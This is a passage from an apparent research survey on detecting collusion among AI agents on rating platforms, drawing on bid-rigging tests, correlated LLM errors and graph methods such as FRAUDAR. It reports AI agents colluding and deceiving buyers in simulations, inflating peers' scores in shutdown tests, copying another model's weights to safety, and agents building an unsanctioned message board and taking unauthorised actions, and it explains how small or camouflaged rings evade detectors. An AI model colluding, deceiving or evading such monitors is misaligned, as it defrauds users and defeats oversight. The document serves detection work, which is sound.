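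The private channel is the more informative of the two tools because agents using it worked out the pact themselves, whereas the secret advice included an explicit instruction not to challenge each other. Letting a partner's bluff pass resembles not downvoting a partner's poor work. But these agents were playing a game that someone had to lose, and a reviewer or a buyer may have much less to gain from such a pact.

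### One seller behind several names

In the used-car market of *Agent Bazaar*, a single deceptive agent controlled all the colluding sellers. Twelve sellers offered cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds, and the agent controlled none, three, six or nine of the sellers. Its accounts sold only poor cars and advertised them as better ones. Buyers rated each purchase, and a seller's reputation was the share of upvotes among the last ten votes it received. When an account's reputation fell below 0.3, the agent replaced it with a new one that started at 0.8.

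In the simulation, a poor car was worth $5,000 and one advertised as mint cost at least $42,500, so a deceived buyer could lose $37,500 or more. Yet the frontier models that acted as buyers avoided most of the fraud. The deceptive agent took less than 5% of revenue with three fake sellers and 10–17% with nine, even though those nine made up three quarters of all sellers. Honest trade also suffered, as buyers became wary and bids dropped from about ten per round to six.

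Honest sellers kept nearly perfect reputations while those of the fake sellers fell to 0.4–0.5, but buyers made poor use of the difference. Instructing buyers to check each listing's price and reputation against its claimed quality cut the deceptive agent's share of revenue by about 30% with six fake sellers, and brought buyers from deep losses to near break-even. This result depends on honest ratings. The fake accounts sold cars but did not rate one another, so the experiment does not show how buyers would fare if the deceptive agent could also upvote its own accounts.

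### Three claims that need different evidence

The claim that AI agents collude, which all these studies may seem to support, could mean that agents can collude when told to, that they do so when they merely have the opportunity, or that they do so unprompted on real rating platforms.

Strong evidence shows that agents can follow instructions to collude, so an operator who wants a collusion ring can create one. Zhou and colleagues told reviewers to favour papers from their own ring, and the reviewers did so. The deceptive seller in *Agent Bazaar* also ran its accounts as designed.

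There is also evidence that agents collude when they merely have the opportunity, but it comes from simulations and varies with the model and the wording. The pacts in Liar's Bar and the self-chosen alliances at the simulated conference are the best examples. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) shows that some models can also recognise willing partners in public without being told how. In all these cases the researchers supplied the private channel, the option to help an ally or the goal of finding an accomplice. Agents in the shutdown tests inflated scores without any such prompt, but the favours were one-sided.

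None of these experiments shows that agents collude unprompted in deployed rating systems. Potter and colleagues ran some tests in software that companies use to build agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro often copied another model's weights to safety, but the scenario was staged and involved no ratings. Outside the laboratory, OpenAI's internal agents built an unsanctioned message board and took unauthorised actions to help one another during a 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but this cooperation did not involve ratings either. A Moltbook post recommending a "cartel" is more relevant, but it does not show that anyone's votes changed, and a human may have told the agent to write it. To establish unprompted collusion, an investigator would need the agents' instructions as well as their votes, and evidence that agents did favours on the condition of getting favours back.

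## Statistical tests for agreement beyond shared taste

A platform rarely has an agent's instructions, so it usually has to start from the votes. Colluding agents agree more often than they would by chance, but so do honest ones, because they judge the same work and often run on similar models. A baseline for honest voting has to account for both of these causes of agreement.

### A worked example with two voters

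Suppose agents A and B each upvote 30 of the 100 items on a site, and 18 items get a vote from both. Two votes are independent if knowing one does not help to predict the other. If A and B voted independently, B would upvote about 30% of A's 30 items, which is 9. More generally, if A upvotes *a* of *N* items and B upvotes *b*, the expected overlap is *ab*/*N* and its variance is

*ab*(*N* − *a*)(*N* − *b*) / (*N*²(*N* − 1)).

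Here the variance is 4.5, so the standard deviation is 2.1. The actual overlap is 4.3 standard deviations above the expected one (z = 4.3). Independent voters would reach an overlap of 18 or more about once in 28,000 tries.

Now suppose that 50 of the items are good, and that each agent upvoted 28 of those and 2 of the rest. By chance, the agents would overlap on 28 × 28/50 of the good items and 2 × 2/50 of the others, or 15.8 in total. The standard deviation is 1.8, so z = 1.3, and honest voters would overlap on 18 or more items about one time in six. The overlap is no longer suspicious, because the votes are consistent with conditional independence, meaning that A's vote does little to predict B's among items of the same quality.

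Which items the agents saw matters as much as the items' quality. If both agents read only the 50 items on the front page and each upvoted 30, the overlap expected by chance would be 30 × 30/50 = 18, the number observed.

The platform also has to decide which items are good without relying on the suspects' own votes. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) compares each judge with the average of the other judges, because including the judge in the average of a five-member panel would shrink its measured deviation by 20%. If A and B were both on that panel and raised a score together, including them both would shrink their measured deviation by 40%. The average should therefore leave out everyone under suspicion.

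Even with a perfect baseline, some honest pairs will appear to collude. A site with 1,000 agents has 499,500 pairs, and if all the agents voted independently as in the first calculation, about 18 pairs would still reach an overlap of 18.

### How Bajari and Ye tested for bid-rigging

Bids for public contracts pose the same problem, since a job that is expensive for one firm is often expensive for its rivals too. Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, tested two properties that competitive bids should have. One is conditional independence, which means that one firm's bid should not help to predict another's after allowing for what everyone knows about the firms' costs. Cartels often violate this by choosing a winner in advance and having the other members submit phantom bids that are too high to win.

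The other property is exchangeability, which means that swapping the parties' identities leaves the expected pattern unchanged. A firm's bid should depend on its own and its rivals' costs, not on who the rivals are. Cartel members violate exchangeability when they compete less fiercely with each other than with outsiders whose costs are similar.

Bajari and Ye studied contracts for sealing road surfaces in Minnesota and the Dakotas from 1994 to 1998. They predicted each bid from the firm's distance to the site, its workload, its experience in the state, and its rivals' distance and spare capacity. The part of a bid that the prediction misses is called the residual. If two firms' residuals have correlation *r* over the *n* contracts on which both bid, then

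z = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)) × √(*n* − 3)

should fall between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time when the bids are conditionally independent. Firms 2 and 4 met on 67 contracts with *r* = −0.52, which gives z = −4.7. The negative sign fits phantom bidding, in which one firm bids high when the other bids low.

Of the 23 pairs that met often enough to test, four failed the test for conditional independence. Bajari and Ye tested exchangeability by checking whether costs affected both firms' bids in the same way, and only firms 2 and 5 failed. Chance alone would produce about one failure in each set of 23 tests. Three of the five failing pairs rarely met and worked in different submarkets, which left two pairs, firms 2 and 4 and firms 2 and 5. The owners of firms 2 and 5 had been punished for rigging bids in the same industry in the 1980s.

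The next step of the study favored competition, with a probability close to 1, even though that history makes the tests look successful. Bajari and Ye calculated the profit margins that competition and each suspected cartel would imply, and compared them with the margins that two industry veterans considered plausible. The first version of their tests had also produced many more failures, because it left out each firm's experience in the state. Bajari and Ye added this variable to the prediction after they described the pattern to contractors, who explained that firms need to know a state's regulations.

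To apply these tests to ratings, a platform would predict each score from the item's quality, topic and position on the page, and from the rater's usual generosity. It would then correlate two raters' residuals on the items both had rated. In a ring of three, A and B both overrate C's work, so this correlation can expose them. Two agents that only upvote each other would go undetected, because neither rates its own work and so they never inflate the same item's score.

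Under exchangeability, if agent A gives a stranger's work a 6, it should also give a 6 to similar work of the same quality by agent B. It is hard to establish that two pieces of work are similar. If A likes short answers and B happens to write them, A will rate B above equally good strangers without favouring B, and a platform that has not measured length will find a violation.

Bajari and Ye also proved that when firms' observable costs never vary, competition and a cartel of some of the firms can explain the bids equally well. Ratings have the same limitation if agent A only ever sees agent B's work under B's name, because no analysis of A's votes can then separate the effect of B's name from the effect of B's style. A cartel of the whole industry could pass both tests if every member added 10% to its competitive bid.

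### Behaviour that no honest party would choose

Missing variables matter less when a test flags only behavior that an honest party would never choose. *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2022) develops such tests for Japanese auctions, where there were often hardly any losing bids just above the winning bid.

It is suspicious when losing bids are never close to the winning bid. Suppose a firm bids *b* for a job costing *c* and wins with probability *Q*(*b*), so its expected profit is (*b* − *c*)*Q*(*b*). If raising the bid by 1% lowers the chance of winning by less than 1%, expected revenue rises and expected cost falls, so the firm should have bid more. Without close losing bids, a slightly higher bid would have won almost as often. A competitive firm would not keep giving up that profit, but a cartel's chosen winner might,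 because the other members have agreed to bid well above it.

*Missing Bids*, a working paper from the same project, finds parts of the data where a higher bid would hardly have changed the chance of winning. Unlike the tests of Bajari and Ye, this argument assumes nothing about what each firm knew about its own or its rivals' costs. The drawback is that a cartel escapes detection if it avoids the few patterns that competition rules out.

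Honest ratings can't be predicted from a profit formula, and an honest rater may like almost anything. Still, a few actions are hard to explain innocently, such as upvoting an empty file or voting on an item before opening it. Giving the same text different scores may be noise, but not if the higher score always goes to the copy with a partner's name on it.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply similar reasoning to errors. They ask two models to judge a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so the test needs no answer key. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and both also accept the true claim in 6 of those 10. The method proves those 6 shared errors and misses the other 4.

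In the worst case Gorbett and colleagues report, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the method could prove that at least 11% were false. A platform could plant opposing claims to find raters that approve everything. This would reveal an error the raters share, but it wouldn't establish that they have a common interest.

### Why language models make the baseline harder

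Shared errors are common among models that have no reason to collude. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models also made similar mistakes when they came from different companies.

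Kim and colleagues' third dataset is closer to a rating platform. Twenty models scored how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and human scores were subtracted to get residuals. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the residuals correlated at about 0.65. With 67 shared items, that correlation would give z = 6.2, a clearer failure than any pair of road-sealing firms produced. Part of the correlation comes from the human scores, because a mistake in a human score enters both models' residuals. A platform that used human scores as its measure of quality would have the same problem.

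Item difficulty explains only a little of the agreement. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify how 1,000 pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes their nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. For human annotators on the same data, the equivalent was 5.8 independent votes.

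Kohli then shuffled each model's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree. This keeps the effect of difficulty and removes any other link between the models. The average correlation fell to 0.06, and the observed value was 65.6 standard deviations above that. A platform that controlled for difficulty and called the remaining agreement collusion would have wrongly flagged all nine judges, which in fact shared a bias. When all nine were wrong, about half the mistakes were labelling something a contradiction when people had not.

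Using different model families helps less than one might hope. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept a false claim with probability

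*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two raters each err 20% of the time, both are wrong on the same item 9.8% of the time when the correlation between their errors is ρ = 0.36, and 8.2% of the time when ρ = 0.26. Choosing more accurate raters can therefore matter more than choosing raters from different model families.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that, without an outside reference or further assumptions, neither the judges' scores nor their disagreement can identify an error they all share. For a marketplace, the reference could be whether delivered code ran or whether the buyer asked for a refund.

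Shared errors also raise the scores that similar models give each other. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. They measured similarity by how much more often two models made the same mistakes than their accuracy would predict. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explained part of this, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, after controlling for it. In one case, a Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and a more accurate Llama model's answers correct 67% of the time. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is judging will mark that mistake as correct, so agents built on similar models can form a cluster of high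 scores without colluding.

The evidence that models prefer their own work is less clear. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each chose the best of three unlabelled blog posts, one from each model. Each chose its own 45–50% of the time, compared with a third by chance. However, a model could also rate its own work highly because the work is good.

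Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style from the comparison by having ten models each pick sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models then rated the sets from 1 to 7 without knowing their source. Seven of the ten gave their own sets higher average scores. After the researchers controlled for the quality of the sets and the severity of the judges, and excluded two judges that used just two adjacent scores for at least 81% of their ratings, the remaining preference was 0.003 points. A platform that forbids agents to rate themselves should still check for this bias, because an agent can rate another copy of the same model.

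Herding also breaks independence, because later voters copy earlier ones. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) studied models that exchange answers before settling on one. The models adopted another agent's view far more readily than they held to their own, and removing the labels that showed who gave each answer reduced this bias. Agents that can see the running score on a platform may behave similarly, so the votes they cast before seeing it make a better baseline.

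Because of all these effects, the average pair of agents is a poor baseline for A and B. A platform can instead compare them with unconnected pairs that run the same two models with similar instructions and saw the same items. If those pairs agree just as often, the agreement between A and B is not unusual.

### Removing a suspected group's reviews

The choice of comparison matters just as much when a test covers a whole group. Rabinovitz and colleagues, in *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, measure how far a group's reviews change which papers a conference accepts. They borrow the idea from Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auctions, which compare the outcome with and without a participant to find that participant's influence. For a conference that accepts *w* papers, the test has five steps:

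1. Rank the papers by average score and accept the top *w*.
2. Delete all reviews by the suspected group, recalculate the averages and accept the top *w* again.
3. Subtract the number of the group's own papers accepted in step 2 from the number in step 1, and divide by *w*.
4. Repeat the calculation for 200 random groups of the same size.
5. Count the random groups with at least as much influence as the suspects. If there are *k*, the p-value is (1 + *k*)/201, and the test flags the suspects when it is below 0.01.

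The last step flags a group only if at most one of the 200 random groups matches its influence. If a conference accepts 859 papers, and 30 of them are the group's when its reviews are counted but only 20 when they are removed, the group's influence is 10/859, or 1.2%. A second version of the test measures how much the group's reviews lower the scores of other people's papers. A third checks for unusually wide disagreement over the group's own papers, which can arise when ring members and honest reviewers score the same paper.

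Rabinovitz and colleagues planted rings in data from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2021, which had 2,594 submissions and 10,022 reviews. The public data do not identify reviewers, so the researchers treated each submission as one reviewer and assigned papers at random, with ring members 2.5 times as likely as others to get a fellow member's paper. The test for lowered scores detected nearly all rings of about 20 or more members that marked down rivals. The test for accepted papers needed rings of about 50, and the test for disagreement needed rings of at least 80 and detected only the more blatant strategies. Together, the three tests came close to perfect detection for rings of about 20 members.

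Those results apply only when someone has already named the suspects. To find unknown rings, the researchers sorted 6,385 reviewers into 79 clusters by research interests and institution. Starting with the most suspicious clusters, they added or removed one reviewer at a time to make each group look as suspicious as possible. A broad list of everyone picked by any of the three searches caught about 80% of a planted ring, but at best about 55% of the names on it were correct. A strict list of people picked by at least two searches was over 90% correct for large rings but caught only about 20% of the members. The broad list had around 150 names even when the ring was small, so for a ring of ten, at least 93% of the people listed would be innocent.

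According to the paper, the chance of flagging an honest group stays below the chosen threshold of 1%. This holds if an honest suspected group is exchangeable with the random groups, meaning that swapping one for the other would not change the expected result. A group chosen because its members have similar profiles does not meet that condition.

For example, a random group of 20 reviewers at ICLR would write about 77 reviews, and on average fewer than one would be of another member's paper. Twenty specialists in one small field might write a quarter of their reviews, about 19, on each other's papers, because conferences match papers to experts. If specialists also value work in their field slightly more than outsiders do, removing their reviews would leave the group with several fewer accepted papers. Almost no random group would lose that many, so the test would flag the specialists even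 though they are honest.

Another problem is that the search adjusts each suspected group many times to raise its score but doesn't adjust the random groups. Rabinovitz and colleagues partly correct for this by comparing the suspected groups' scores with the highest score among 79 random groups, one for each initial cluster. That accounts for the choice of cluster but not for the adjustments that follow.

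They also ran the whole search on the ICLR data without a planted ring and found nothing significant. This is some reassurance that the search doesn't raise false alarms, but it doesn't show whether shared taste could cause one. The researchers had matched the anonymous reviewers to author profiles at random, so two reviewers with similar profiles had no more taste in common than any other two.

A fairer test would draw its comparison groups from the same field and repeat the full search for each one. For AI agents, these groups should have the same mix of models and instructions as the suspects. Otherwise, twenty honest copies of one model could look like a ring. The method also stops working when a ring makes up more than half of the reviewers, because the ring then sets the standard. If one model ran most of the agents on a platform, its taste would have the same effect.

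### Experiments a platform can run

A platform can change what its raters see, most simply by hiding the authors' names, instead of correcting for everything afterwards. If A then stops rating B generously, A was responding to the name. If the generosity remains, A may like B's style or recognise B by it. Margalit and colleagues hid the names in their test of 12 models but note that writing style could still reveal the author.

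To test whether knowing each other's identity affects how much models agree, a platform has to hide their names everywhere. Dietrich (2026), in *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, studied a system in which several models score political statements and can learn each other's identity in more than one way. Visible names made models more inclined to go along with each other when they all came from one family, and less inclined in a mixed group. This pattern appeared only when every identity was hidden for comparison, so a platform that hid only some of the names could wrongly conclude that it had no problem.

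Assigning raters at random prevents A from seeking out B's work and stops specialists from rating mostly each other. It would remove much of the false alarm in the example of the twenty specialists. It cannot distinguish whether A favours B as a partner or likes B's style, because A may rate B's work generously for either reason when assigned it. Randomly assigned raters may also know less about the work they rate.

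Swapping the author's name on identical work separates the effect of the name from that of the style, because the style stays the same. When Saraf and colleagues switched the model names on blog posts, the share of votes for a post moved by up to 50 percentage points and quality ratings by up to 12. Claude's name raised scores and Gemini's lowered them, whoever had written the post.

Real names carry reputations, so Chae and colleagues labelled sets of story elements only as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". Sets with the first label scored an average of 4.9 out of 7 and those with the second 4.5, while the true source made almost no difference. All ten judges rated work higher when the label called it their own. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), in which models scored 90 texts 12 times under each label, found that even a filename can affect scores. The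 size of the effect often depended on the text, so a platform should test name swaps on many items.

| Experiment | If A favours B as a partner | If A likes B's style | Tests with LLM raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide names | B's advantage shrinks unless A recognises the style | No change | Margalit and colleagues; Dietrich |
| Assign raters at random | A rates B less often, but still generously | The same | None of these studies tested partners |
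| Swap names on identical work | The advantage follows the name | The advantage stays with the text | Saraf and colleagues; Chae and colleagues; *Same Text, Different Filename* |

None of these name swaps used the name of someone who had exchanged favours with the rater. To test whether agent A favours such a partner, B, a platform could show A the same text under B's name and under the name of a stranger with an equally good reputation. A higher score under B's name would show that A favours B. The platform could then test whether A does so in the hope of a return by making B appear to have stopped upvoting A.

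Such an experiment is practical for a few suspected pairs but not for every pair on a site. Suppose A favours B by 0.4 points, the size of the effect that Chae and colleagues found, and the difference between two scores for the same text has a standard deviation of 1 point. Testing one pair with an 80% chance of finding the effect and a 5% false-positive rate takes about 49 texts. Keeping the chance of any false accusation at 5% raises this to about 93 texts per pair for 20 pairs, and to about 240 per pair for all 499,500 pairs on a site with 1,000 agents, or some 120 million comparisons. A platform would do better to pick out suspicious pairs with the tests on existing votes and swap names only for those. It should show the altered copies only to the suspected agents and keep the resulting scores out of the public total, so that buyers never see a false name.

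## Dense groups and common owners in the rating graph

The tests on existing votes work best when someone has already identified suspects. Graph methods instead search the whole rating graph for raters who have unusually many links to the same targets.

### Groups that review the same products

In *Spotting Fake Reviewer Groups in Consumer Reviews*, Mukherjee, Liu and Glance (2012) looked for groups of people who repeatedly reviewed the same products. They used frequent itemset mining, a technique that shops use to find goods that customers often buy together. They treated each product as a shopping basket and its reviewers as the items in it, so the search listed every set of reviewers who had at least a few products in common. They then ranked these sets by how much their members behaved like colluders and by the relationships among the groups, reviewers and products.

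Mukherjee and colleagues were surprised to find that labeling groups as fake was much easier than labeling individual reviewers. A human judge can tell little from a single five-star review of a blender, but would struggle to find an innocent reason for the same four strangers to all praise the same six obscure products.

This approach is limited because it depends on the same accounts appearing together several times. Suppose a broker has 100 accounts and uses a random 10 of them for each of 50 products. Any three of the accounts would share only 0.04 products on average, so few of these sets would stand out. But the 100 accounts and 50 products would have 500 links between them, and a method that examines the whole block could find them.

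### How FRAUDAR scores a group

Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, score such blocks. In its simplest form, the score of a set of raters and items is the number of links inside the set divided by the number of nodes:

score = links / (raters + items).

Dividing by the number of nodes favours groups that are both large and tightly connected. If the score were the share of possible links that are present, a single rater linked to a single item would get 100%. If it were the number of links, the whole site would always score highest.

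Suppose five colluding raters each rate all five of their partners. This ring has 25 links and 10 nodes, so it scores 2.5 links per node. On the same site, twenty honest specialists each rate six of the twenty items in their field, which gives 120 links, 40 nodes and a score of 3.0. The detector therefore flags the specialists first, even though they have only 30% of their possible links and the ring has all of its own.

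A complete ring of *n* raters and *n* partners has *n*² links and 2*n* nodes, so its score, links divided by nodes, is *n*/2. It ties with the specialists at six raters and six partners and overtakes them at seven of each. If the ring consists of *n* agents that rate one another but cannot rate themselves, it has *n*(*n* − 1) links across the same 2*n* nodes, because each agent counts as both a rater and a partner. Its score is then (*n* − 1)/2, so it needs eight members to overtake the specialists.

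Popular items create another problem, because many honest people rate them and their links add up. FRAUDAR therefore gives less weight to a link to a popular item. If an item has *d* ratings in total, each of them counts as

1 / log(*d* + 5).

The weighting protects specialists only if outsiders also rate their items, so it doesn't help a small field whose members are the only people who rate its work. When nobody else rates either group's items, the specialists score 1.25 and the ring 1.09, using natural logarithms. Once each of the specialists' items has five ratings from outsiders, the specialists' score drops to 1.08, below the ring's.

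The same weighting can hide a ring that succeeds in attracting honest ratings. If each partner's five ring ratings attract 95 honest ones, the ring's score falls from 1.09 to 0.54. Hooi and colleagues assume in their calculations that fraudulent ratings make up at least half of a customer's total. This assumption is reasonable for a restaurant that buys most of its reviews, but less so for an agent that needs only a few early upvotes to get noticed.

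### Finding the densest group

There are far too many sets of raters and items to score them all, so FRAUDAR uses a greedy procedure that takes the best step available at each point:

1. Start with all the raters and items.
2. Add up the weights of each node's links, and remove the node with the smallest total.
3. Record the score of the set that remains.
4. Repeat until no nodes are left, then return the set with the highest recorded score.

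Suppose the ring of five raters and five partners shares a site with twenty people who have each rated one separate item. The whole site has 45 links and 50 nodes, so it scores 0.9. The procedure first removes the people and items with a single link, and the score rises to 2.5 once only the ring is left. Removing one more rater would lower the score to 20/9, or about 2.2, so the procedure returns the ring. The running time grows almost in proportion to the number of links, which makes the method practical for very large sites.

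The result always scores at least half as much as the best possible set. Each node in the best set must have links worth at least that set's score, because otherwise dropping the node would raise the score. Just before the procedure first removes one of these nodes, every node still present must also have links worth at least that score, because the procedure always removes the node with the weakest links. Adding up the links of all these nodes counts each link twice, so the set they form scores at least half as much as the best one.

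This limits how dense an undetected ring can be. If a ring scores more than 6.0, the returned set must score above 3.0. If no honest group scores above 3.0, that set must include some of the ring. With unweighted links, this guarantee starts to apply to a ring of thirteen raters and thirteen partners. The procedure often does better than its guarantee. For example, it would find the ring of seven exactly, because it removes the specialists, who have six links each, before the ring members, who have seven.

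The share of possible links that fraudulent accounts can make without being detected depends on how tightly honest users cluster. On a network of TripAdvisor reviews, Hooi and colleagues calculated that 50 fraudulent accounts reviewing between 100 and 1,000 products would have to make fewer than 2% of the possible links to avoid detection. They found weaker limits on other sites and attributed the difference mainly to the densest honest blocks.

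### Why camouflage does not lower the score

A ring can camouflage itself by also rating ordinary items. If each of the five raters in the example adds 45 honest ratings of other items, the share of their ratings that goes to their partners, which a detector might measure, falls from 100% to 10%.

FRAUDAR's score for the ring stays the same. The extra links go to items outside the block, so the block still has 25 links and 10 nodes. The weights inside the block also stay the same, because each depends on how many ratings the partner has received, and the camouflage doesn't change that number. If FRAUDAR gave less weight to links from raters who rate many items, a ring member could reduce the weight of its suspicious ratings by adding harmless ones.

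However, camouflage can change which other accounts the detector flags. If all five raters also rate the same five honest sellers, and links have equal weight, the larger block has 50 links and 15 nodes. It scores 3.3, so FRAUDAR would return the honest sellers along with the ring. *BadLink* (2018), which proposes a competing method, measured FRAUDAR's precision at 0.82 in a test where each fraudulent account wrote 15 reviews and added random camouflage. It also reports that FRAUDAR fails when camouflage makes the density of fraudulent and honest users similar.

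Hooi and colleagues tested their method, FRAUDAR, by planting 200 fraudulent accounts and 200 customers in a sample of Amazon reviews. FRAUDAR scored above 0.95 on a measure that combines precision and hit rate, with or without camouflage, once the planted accounts made at least 4% of the possible links to their customers. The rest of the sample had only 0.06% of its possible links, so the planted block was easy to distinguish.

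The researchers also ran FRAUDAR on a 2009 snapshot of Twitter with 1.47 billion follower links. It found 4,031 accounts that followed, on average, 68% of the same 4,313 accounts. The researchers checked a sample by hand without knowing which accounts FRAUDAR had flagged. They classed 57% of the flagged followers in the sample as fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of unflagged accounts with similar numbers of followers. Many of the flagged accounts had advertised services for gaining followers, which is good evidence that the method found a real scheme.

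### What graph neural networks add

FRAUDAR applies a fixed formula, whereas a graph neural network learns from data what a suspicious account looks like. The network describes each node with a list of numbers, such as an account's age and average rating, and repeatedly mixes in the numbers of the node's neighbours. After two rounds, an account's list reflects both the items it rated and the other accounts that rated them. The network can therefore combine links with text and timing. Recent networks have reached AUROCs above 0.9 on the most common benchmarks, which use Yelp and Amazon reviews. The Yelp labels come from the site's own filter and the Amazon labels from how helpful other shoppers found each reviewer, so these results do not show that the networks can find rings. *Fake Reviewer Group Detection in Online Review Systems* (2021) presents a method that searches for whole groups without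 labelled examples. Agents may be able to choose links that mislead a trained network.

### Why small rings escape among conference reviewers

Dense groups are a much weaker clue in a community whose honest members already have many links. The paper-bidding study by Jecmen and colleagues tested FRAUDAR and five other methods in such a community. Members of a ring there aimed to review each other's papers. A positive bid doubled the score used to match a reviewer to a paper. Each paper got three reviewers, and no reviewer got more than six papers.

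The researchers first searched for honest groups that already looked like rings. At the 2021 conference, at least one group of five honest reviewers had made 80% of the possible bids on one another's papers. In the larger, partly synthetic dataset, some honest groups of four had made every possible bid. No method could make a ring of that size and density stand out by its bids alone.

When Jecmen and colleagues planted rings of eight to twelve reviewers who had each bid on at least one paper by every other member, no method identified them reliably. For a ring of ten, the best method's average overlap with the planted ring was only 31%. Larger rings should have been easier to find, because no group of that size among the honest reviewers at the 2021 conference had bid on one another's papers this way.

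Part of the failure comes from how groups are scored. Ten reviewers who all bid on each other's papers have nine links per person. A group of 200 honest reviewers with ten links each inside the group would score higher, so a method that maximised links per person would return that group instead. The simplest method in the study did consistently return far too many reviewers.

A more thorough search did not solve the problem, because the highest-scoring group was not the real ring. With more starting points, one of the methods often found groups that scored higher but overlapped less with the ring.

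FRAUDAR did well on the 2021 data when a ring had at least 20 members who made at least 80% of the possible bids. It completely missed a ring of 14 that made every possible bid, and it did worse on the larger dataset.

Colluders in undetected rings still obtained assignments to up to 30% of their partners' papers in the 2021 data, and up to 54% of ring members had at least one paper reviewed by another member. In the larger dataset, these maximums were 24% and 35%.

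Jecmen and colleagues chose colluders at random from the reviewers who had written papers. Real colluders probably work in the same field, where honest reviewers would bid on one another's papers anyway, so Zhou and colleagues formed the rings in their simulated conference from reviewers whose expertise suited each other's papers. The problem had become urgent in July 2026, when the organisers of the AI conference AAAI-27 reported evidence that reviewers were coordinating their bids outside the conference system.

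In one test, 18 of the 140 simulated reviewers colluded in eight small rings. FRAUDAR flagged 97 reviewers, including 15 of the 18, but 97 reviewers picked at random would include 12 or 13 colluders. When the same 18 reviewers behaved honestly in a separate run, FRAUDAR still flagged 13 of them, because it was mostly detecting shared expertise.

Keeping only the strongest bids gave a much more precise result. TellTail, which compares the number of links in a group with the number expected from its members' overall activity, then flagged about four reviewers on average. About three of them were colluders, so it still missed around 15 of the 18 colluders. The filter also relied on knowing that simulated colluders always placed the highest possible bid on their partners' papers, which real colluders could easily avoid doing.

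Each method returns a single group, but the colluders were in eight, which is part of the problem. One remedy is to remove the densest group and search again. *Search Rank Fraud De-Anonymization in Online Systems* (2018) compared this approach with its own method for grouping an app's fake reviewer accounts by the worker who controlled them. The paper's method met a 90% coverage standard on 416 of 640 apps, and the repeated search did worse. Even a perfect search for several groups would not help at a conference if honest specialists form groups as dense as the colluders'.

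### Why the approach works on Amazon

Network structure was far more useful in *Detecting Fake Review Buyers Using Network Structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2022), which studied products on Amazon. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) had found sellers buying reviews in large private groups on Facebook and other sites. The researchers could therefore observe directly which products bought reviews and did not have to plant artificial rings.

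Products that bought reviews formed tight clusters in the network because they relied on the same reviewers. This let He and colleagues identify the buyers with high accuracy, both with a model trained on known cases and with a method that needed no labels. They also applied the method to Amazon's entire home and kitchen category of 65,000 products, 11 million reviews and 6.1 million reviewers. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the search flagged about 1,500 products, and the researchers' own model then rated a large share of them as likely buyers. Those ratings are weaker evidence than direct observation of review buying.

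Another Amazon study, *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, also supports the approach. It used only public data and recovered 92.2% of the recruited reviewers that the researchers had observed independently. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 were for products that brokers had advertised in Facebook groups.

The results differ from those at conferences mainly because unrelated Amazon products share so few reviewers. In the home and kitchen category, the average product has about 169 reviews and the average reviewer has written fewer than two. If the 6.1 million reviewers chose products at random, two average products would share about 0.005 reviewers (169 × 169 / 6.1 million), so even two or three would be surprising. In the simulated conference, each reviewer bid on 20 of the 100 papers, so two reviewers would have 4 papers in common on average if they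 bid at random, and more if they worked in the same field.

Buying fake reviews also leaves evidence in the rating graph. A seller who wants a hundred reviews must use paid reviewers, who also work for other sellers, so products from different sellers form clusters with reviewers in common. Sellers cannot easily avoid these clusters, He and colleagues argue, because they follow from how the market works. Two conference reviewers who help each other need no broker or shared workforce, so they may not leave such a cluster.

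Jecmen and colleagues also note that fraudsters on Amazon want the fake review itself, whereas colluders at a conference bid only to obtain a paper to review. Each fake review on Amazon therefore adds a link that a detector can use. Because fake reviewer accounts are hard to create, conference colluders also tend to use their real identities, which have ordinary histories.

The two studies also measured success differently. He and colleagues had to decide whether sellers had bought reviews for each product, while the conference study compared a detector's list with the exact members of a small ring. A method that found half of a large cluster would be useful to Amazon but could ruin the reputations of several honest reviewers.

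An operator that sells upvotes from thousands of agent accounts would probably leave clusters like those on Amazon. A few independent agents that favour each other on a small forum would look more like conference reviewers, especially if all the agents on the forum run on similar models and like the same posts.

### Tracing reviewers to a common funder

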